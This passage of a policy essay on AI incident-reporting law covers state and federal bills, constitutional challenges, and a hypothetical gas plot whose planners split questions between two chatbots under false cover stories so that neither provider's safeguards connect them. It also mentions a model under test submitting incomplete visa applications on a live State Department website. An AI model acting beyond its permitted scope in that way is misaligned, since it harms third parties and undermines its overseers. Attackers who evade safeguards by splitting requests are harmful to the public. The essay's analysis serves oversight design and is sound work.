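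Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed parts of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced a narrower bill on independent audits and transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Congress had not enacted it by early December.

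Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill wouldn't require evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only if it convinced a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

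In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a stricter plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Evaluators inside a company might see near misses and internal discussions that would not appear in a formal report. How much they could tell the government or the public would depend on confidentiality rules that are not settled in the outline. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The plan was still a proposal in early December.

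A federal law could reduce duplication without ending the states' access. California and New York both let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved. New York would still receive copies of the federal reports, while California's law doesn't require them. But if Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker duty, authorities could get less information than they do now.

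### Constitutional challenges to compelled disclosure

In the United States, a developer can also argue that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment, which protects people and companies from some laws that force them to speak. Courts are more likely to uphold a law that requires facts about a product. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome.

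*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows where that tolerance may end. A California law required large social media companies to report to the state on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, with statistics on the posts they had flagged under them. X, formerly Twitter, sued, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they made a company reveal its opinions on contentious political subjects. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce them.

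The requirement to report statistics failed along with the requirement to report definitions. A law that required AI developers to count conversations containing "extremism" would invite the same objection, because they would first have to decide what extremism is. Counting all conversations or confirmed hospital admissions requires much less judgment. Supporters of incident reports can add that companies have long had to report device failures, accidents and financial losses.

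A duty to report to the government can still raise a First Amendment problem when the reports are confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities disclose their major donors to the state, even though the state was supposed to keep the names secret. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit objected to a law that made online businesses write assessments of how their services might harm children. SB 53's duties to publish a safety framework and summarize catastrophic risks resemble those assessments more than its duty to report incidents does. California could answer that developers choose their own assessment methods, and that the danger of a biological weapon is less a matter of political opinion than the meaning of hate speech.

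California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) notes that the summary must address 12 topics. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging AB 2013 in a lawsuit filed in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. The Fifth requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the Fourteenth extends that rule to the states.

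On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). California replied in July that the summaries help consumers choose between products and are "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026).

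Outside groups have supported the state. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about AI and that transparency laws can weaken that control. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from a nonprofit that also sides with California, says Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. Their efforts make it harder to argue that compliance is impossible, though another developer's secrets might be more valuable or easier to infer from a summary. CAIDP expected the appeals court to rule later in 2026.

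The trade secret argument is strongest when a law makes a company publish something valuable that it reasonably expected to keep private. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the government disclosing and using its safety data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that breaking an explicit statutory promise of confidentiality could amount to taking them. But the company had no such claim for data it submitted when the law already said the government might disclose them.

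The incident reporting rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are less open to compensation claims than rules requiring training data summaries, because the states keep incident reports out of public records. If a legislature later decided to publish reports it had promised to keep secret, developers would have a good argument for compensation under *Monsanto*. The legislature could avoid much of that risk by stating at the outset which parts of each report will be public.

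## A worked example: the same events under four legal arrangements

In this hypothetical case, a group in the United States plans to release a toxic gas in a public building and splits its questions between two AI companies. It asks Provider A's chatbot how to make a certain chemical, saying it is developing a pesticide. It asks Provider B's chatbot about ventilation in large buildings, saying it is planning a fire drill. At each company, a filter flags the account and a reviewer reads the conversation. Each reviewer finds the explanation plausible but can't verify it, and takes no action. The group paid for both accounts with the same card, so anyone who saw both companies' records could connect the accounts.

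The case is invented, but people who misuse AI do move between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes banned accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware and asked it about automating further with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Many requests of this kind, such as those to translate text or modify code, fall into what OpenAI calls a "gray zone," where only context separates abuse from ordinary work.

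A refusal by one provider may not stop a project either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help.

The table shows the gas plot under four legal arrangements, assuming that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots and that neither reviewer believes there is an emergency.

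| | Promises only | Permission with protections | Duty alone | Duty with matching exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may look at the conversations? | Each company, at its own | The same | The same | The same, and the authority may read reported excerpts |
| Who keeps them? | Each company decides | Each company decides | Each company decides | Both companies must keep flagged conversations for a year |
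| Who reports to the authority? | Nobody | Either company, if it chooses | Both, without the conversation or the card | Both, with excerpts and the card |
| Who may combine the records? | Nobody | A sharing center, if both companies join | The authority, but it has nothing to match | The authority, which must compare reports |
| Who may warn Provider B? | Provider A, with account details only | Provider A or the center, with excerpts too | Provider A, with account details only | The authority must, and Provider A may |

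### Promises only

The Stored Communications Act would let Provider A give Provider B the account details, because Provider B isn't a government body. But Provider A's reviewer has closed the case, and its lawyer would hesitate to send a customer's details to a rival on a weak suspicion.

The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement probably wouldn't help, because a paying customer who asks a plausible question about pesticides isn't attacking a model or revealing a dangerous capability.

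Companies' own safety policies give them a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored xAI 25% for sharing information with other companies and governments, partly because xAI says only that it "may" do so.

Voluntary disclosure does sometimes link one actor's activity across companies. After Anthropic published a detailed account of an influence operation, OpenAI linked the operation to an actor whose accounts it had banned the year before. But by then each company had caught the actor separately. In the gas plot, neither company has caught anyone, so neither has anything to publish.

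### Permission with protections

Now suppose that Congress lets AI companies share information about suspected weapons projects with one another and with an agency, despite other laws, and protects them from lawsuits over the sharing. S. 5105, which Schiff and Banks introduced in July, would do part of this. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Schiff's office, argues that current law permits companies to share information about cyber threats but gives no equivalent protection for sharing information about AI threats. The bill would exempt the sharing only from antitrust law, so Provider A would still need a privacy exception before it sent the conversation.

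With both protections, Provider A could send Provider B the card details and an excerpt. Provider B would find its own account, read the two halves together and alert the FBI under the emergency exception. The plot would fail, provided that Provider A's reviewer chose to share a case that seemed plausible. Sharing would still be voluntary, though a supporter quoted by Senator Schiff's office (2026) says that protected companies "lose the excuse for staying silent."

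A sharing center would help because it could collect weak suspicions that no single reviewer would act on. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the Department of Homeland Security establish one for frontier developers, data center operators and national security agencies. The federal government's AI Action Plan also calls for a center, but for critical infrastructure sectors that use AI rather than the companies that develop it. If only Provider A joined, the center would have information about just half of the plot.

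Permission to share data also doesn't create the working relationships needed to share it. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), practitioners say that child safety hotlines, police and industry still have trouble exchanging data, although US law has long required companies to report abuse material and protected them when they do.

### A duty alone

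A duty to report incidents may not apply to the plot. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would not require a report because nobody has been hurt. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with an incident reporting law.

The July text of the federal *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the narrower bill from Obernolte and Trahan, had a similar trigger. Two customers asking ordinary questions wouldn't meet it.

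Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) goes further. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that it was introduced on June 25. The bill would give developers seven days to report, among other things, a capability that could help people build chemical weapons they couldn't otherwise build. But this requirement depends on what a model can do, and an answer about ventilation reveals no dangerous capability, because the danger comes from combining the answers.

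Suppose instead that a statute requires a report whenever a reviewer can't rule out that a user is working on a weapon. Both companies must file, but if the statute contains no exception to the Stored Communications Act, their lawyers will remove the conversations and card details from the reports. The authority receives one vague account of someone interested in pesticides and another of someone interested in ventilation, among many similar reports. It could ask a judge for a warrant, but neither report contains much to justify one.

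A demand from the executive branch has the same weakness. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes what followed Anthropic's disclosure in October that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, then put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Officials can't suspend a privacy statute by announcement, so a company following the new process would still need an exception to the statute before including a user's conversation in a report.

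### A duty with matching exceptions

The last arrangement has the same trigger, but the statute lets each company include the relevant excerpt and the account's payment details in its report. Provider A files its report, and Provider B files one a week later. The authority's software finds the same payment card in both reports. An analyst reads the excerpts side by side and has good reason to call the police, who can seek a warrant for everything else. The authority also sends the card details to other providers, in case the group used a third.

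This arrangement brings the two halves together without either company volunteering anything. But it still relies on each company's filter, because a law ordering companies to search would raise a Fourth Amendment problem. If Provider B's filter is poor and misses the account, Provider B has nothing to report. It might still find the account after the authority's warning, since it would then know which card to look for.

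A more careful group could use two cards. It could also run half of its questions on an open-weight model on its own computer, where no provider would see them. The Chinese operation that OpenAI described used locally deployed models as well as ChatGPT. The duty would catch careless groups and hinder others, which is useful but less than its supporters may hope for.

### Why reports need usage totals and a check on detection

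Suppose the duty has been in force for a year and the authority wants to know which company's models cause more incidents. Provider A has filed 60 reports and Provider B 30. When the authority learns how many conversations each company handled, it finds that Provider A filed a third as many reports per conversation as Provider B. This makes Provider A look safer, but only because it reports a much smaller share of its incidents.

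| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 60 | 30 |
| Conversations | 600 million | 100 million |
| Reported incidents per million conversations | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Share of incidents reported | 20% | 75% |
| Actual incidents | 300 | 40 |
| Actual incidents per million conversations | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The last row rearranges the formula for medical device reports:

*actual rate = reports ÷ (share of incidents reported × conversations)*

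Provider A's reported incident rate is a third of Provider B's. Provider A's actual rate is nevertheless higher if Provider B reports more than three times as large a share of its incidents as Provider A does. Here, Provider B reports 3.75 times as large a share, so Provider A's actual rate is 25% higher. If the authority ranked companies by reported rates, it would reward Provider A for looking less carefully for incidents.

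The companies can easily count conversations, but nobody can tell from a log what share of incidents was reported. An auditor who drew a million of Provider A's conversations at random would probably find no incidents, since the actual rate is one in two million conversations.

An alternative is to compare the company's incident reports with the public's. Suppose members of the public send the authority 50 confirmed incidents involving Provider A, and the company had reported 10 of them. That suggests the company reports about 20% of its incidents. If the public sends 20 involving Provider B and the company had reported 15, the estimate is about 75%. This method assumes that the two lists are independent. But companies often notice the same incidents that lead users to complain, so the estimate will tend to be too high.

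An auditor can also act out 100 incidents from ordinary accounts and count how many the company detects. Staged incidents may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, but the auditor can use the same set at every company. Frontier developers may soon have people to run such tests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House task force has given these developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

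The totals also need some detail. If Provider B's customers mostly ask about medicine and Provider A's mostly want help with homework, Provider B may have more incidents even if its model is equally safe. Stein and colleagues suggest collecting data on the volume of use by industry, region and purpose, and on how often a model uses tools such as a web browser. Six hours of an agent working alone shouldn't count as the same amount of use as a one-minute chat.

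### What companies can disclose without an exception

Usage totals need no exception to the Stored Communications Act if they reveal nothing about a particular customer. Summaries of what people talk about can go further, and Anthropic's Clio is the best-known tool for producing them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such summaries, sets out Clio's main stages:

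1. A language model describes each conversation briefly, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. The system discards small clusters, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations, and summarizes the rest.
4. Another model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, where 1 means that it contains direct identifiers such as names.

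A regulator could learn from Clio's results that requests for medical advice had doubled, or that people in one region used a chatbot mainly for legal help. Clio can also reveal some misuse that no single conversation shows. Anthropic has described using it to find a network of accounts that produced spam for search engines.

The safeguards can fail. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details might survive several stages if those stages miss the same kinds of detail, and that a summary could expose something sensitive about a small community without naming anyone in it. In 2025, Google researchers proposed a stricter design called Urania. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single conversation can change the published result by more than a set amount. This guarantee is mathematical and doesn't depend on a model detecting every name, but the noise hides rare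 topics.

An investigator of the gas plot needs to see rare topics. The group's few conversations would either be absorbed into a large cluster about pesticides or be left out because they fall below the minimum cluster size. Even perfect summaries from both companies wouldn't show that the same customer asked both sets of questions, because the method removes the details that connect them.

An authority also can't tell from summaries what happened to a user afterwards, or which answer led to an injury. It could do much of its everyday monitoring with totals and summaries alone, and should probably start there. It needs an exception when it has to reconstruct one event, connect records from different companies or find a particular person.

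### What a statute has to specify

Each element in the table addresses a way the plot could go unnoticed, the rates could be misleading, or the law could harm an innocent person.

| Element | What the law should specify | What may happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Listed harms, and observable events such as a reviewer being unable to rule out weapons work | Companies wait for casualties or report everything |
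| Data fields | Dates of the event and its discovery, model version, relevant excerpts, account identifiers; usage totals every quarter | The authority can't match reports or calculate rates |
| Recipient | One agency that must compare reports and warn providers | Each half of the plot sits in a different office |
| Retention | How long companies keep flagged conversations, and when the agency deletes reports | Evidence disappears, or innocent users stay on file |
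| Limits on reuse | Which serious dangers the agency and police may use reports to address | Police search the reports for minor crimes |
| Privacy exception | Which privacy laws give way, for which data and recipients | Lawyers remove the details that matter |
| Competition clause | What rivals may tell one another about a threat, excluding prices and release plans | Urgent warnings wait for the agency |
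| Shield | Protection for the report but not for the original records | Companies write very little, or hide evidence from injured users |
| Near-miss channel | A voluntary, confidential route with its own staff | Near misses swamp the serious reports or go unrecorded |

Moran's bill contains several of these elements. It would keep reports out of court, preserve legal privilege, and still let people sue over the incident itself using other evidence. Developers could face fines of up to $2 million a day. Unusually, the bill would also require them to report near misses, where only luck prevented serious harm, for example because a user lacked the skill to carry it out. These reports would go through the same channel as reports of actual incidents, so the threshold would need to be high to avoid sending the agency more reports than it can handle.

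The U.S. House of Representatives text of Moran's bill has no express privacy exception, requires no usage totals and doesn't provide for warning other developers. Its list of required contents includes the date the developer discovered a problem but not the date the problem occurred. The time between those dates is a useful measure of how well a company detects incidents. For example, Anthropic's model submitted its visa applications in May and August, and the company disclosed them in October. Without the date of discovery, nobody can tell how much of the delay was in detecting the applications and how much was in reporting them.

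The bill's limits on reuse protect the developer but not the user. Governments couldn't use a report to regulate the developer, or to penalize it for anything except breaking the reporting law. The agency could still pass a reported conversation to the police, and nothing in the bill would limit them to investigating the danger that prompted the report.

A competition clause in S. 5105 could fill one of the gaps. The choice of recipient may also become easier. According to Hashim and colleagues, the three most serious frontier AI proposals before Congress in early December would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. That is a change for the FRONTIER Act, whose July version would have barred states from imposing their own incident reporting duties, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative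 Trahan's office.

### Surveillance, overload and unread reports

Even a carefully drafted duty sends the government information about innocent people, since most people who ask about pesticides, for example, want to kill insects. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the data-sharing and audit rules in the June federal draft endangered "trade secrets and private records," as the Washington Examiner reported. The concern about private records is sound, even though industry groups have their own reasons to oppose such rules.

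The companies could reduce the intrusion by sending codes first. Each would use a secret key that the agency doesn't have to convert its flagged users' card numbers into codes. The same card always produces the same code, so the agency could spot a match without learning the number. It would receive excerpts only for matching accounts. A conversation that was alarming by itself would still go to the agency at once.

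Some matches would involve innocent people. Suppose Provider A flags 2,000 accounts a year that its reviewers can't clear. If a tenth of those people also use Provider B, and Provider B flags one in 20 of them, there will be 10 matches even in a year with no plots. A match should therefore be grounds for an analyst to read two excerpts, but not for a police visit. People who know about the system may also confide less in chatbots, and coding doesn't solve that problem.

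The same figures help answer the objection that a duty would produce too many reports. If Provider B flags another 1,000 accounts, the agency receives 3,000 reports a year, or about 12 per working day, which a small team could read. If the law required a report every time an automatic filter reacted, the number might be hundreds of times higher. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information without context or priority becomes noise, and that warnings get lost when nobody has the job of receiving them. A duty that requires a human review before each report and names a recipient addresses both problems.

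The objection that authorities won't analyze what they receive is harder to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar point about a proposal for mandatory government testing before release. Developers could release their models if the testers missed their deadline, so the requirement would bind developers only as far as the testers had enough staff and tools. An unread incident report has even less force. Before the Washington air collision, the FAA had nearly all the relevant data and still missed the danger.

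A statute can put duties on the agency as well as on the companies. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require officials to review every developer's report. Moran's bill would give the commerce secretary 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about a report of imminent or ongoing serious harm. Neither bill's reporting provisions require anyone to compare reports from different companies, the step that exposes the gas plot.

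Stein and colleagues note that incident reporting in health care works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. An AI agency could have fixed deadlines for comparing a report with earlier ones, warning other providers and publishing how long each step took. If Congress won't pay for the staff to meet those deadlines, a narrower trigger for reporting would be safer than a broad one, because reports reveal users' data and protect no one if they go unread.
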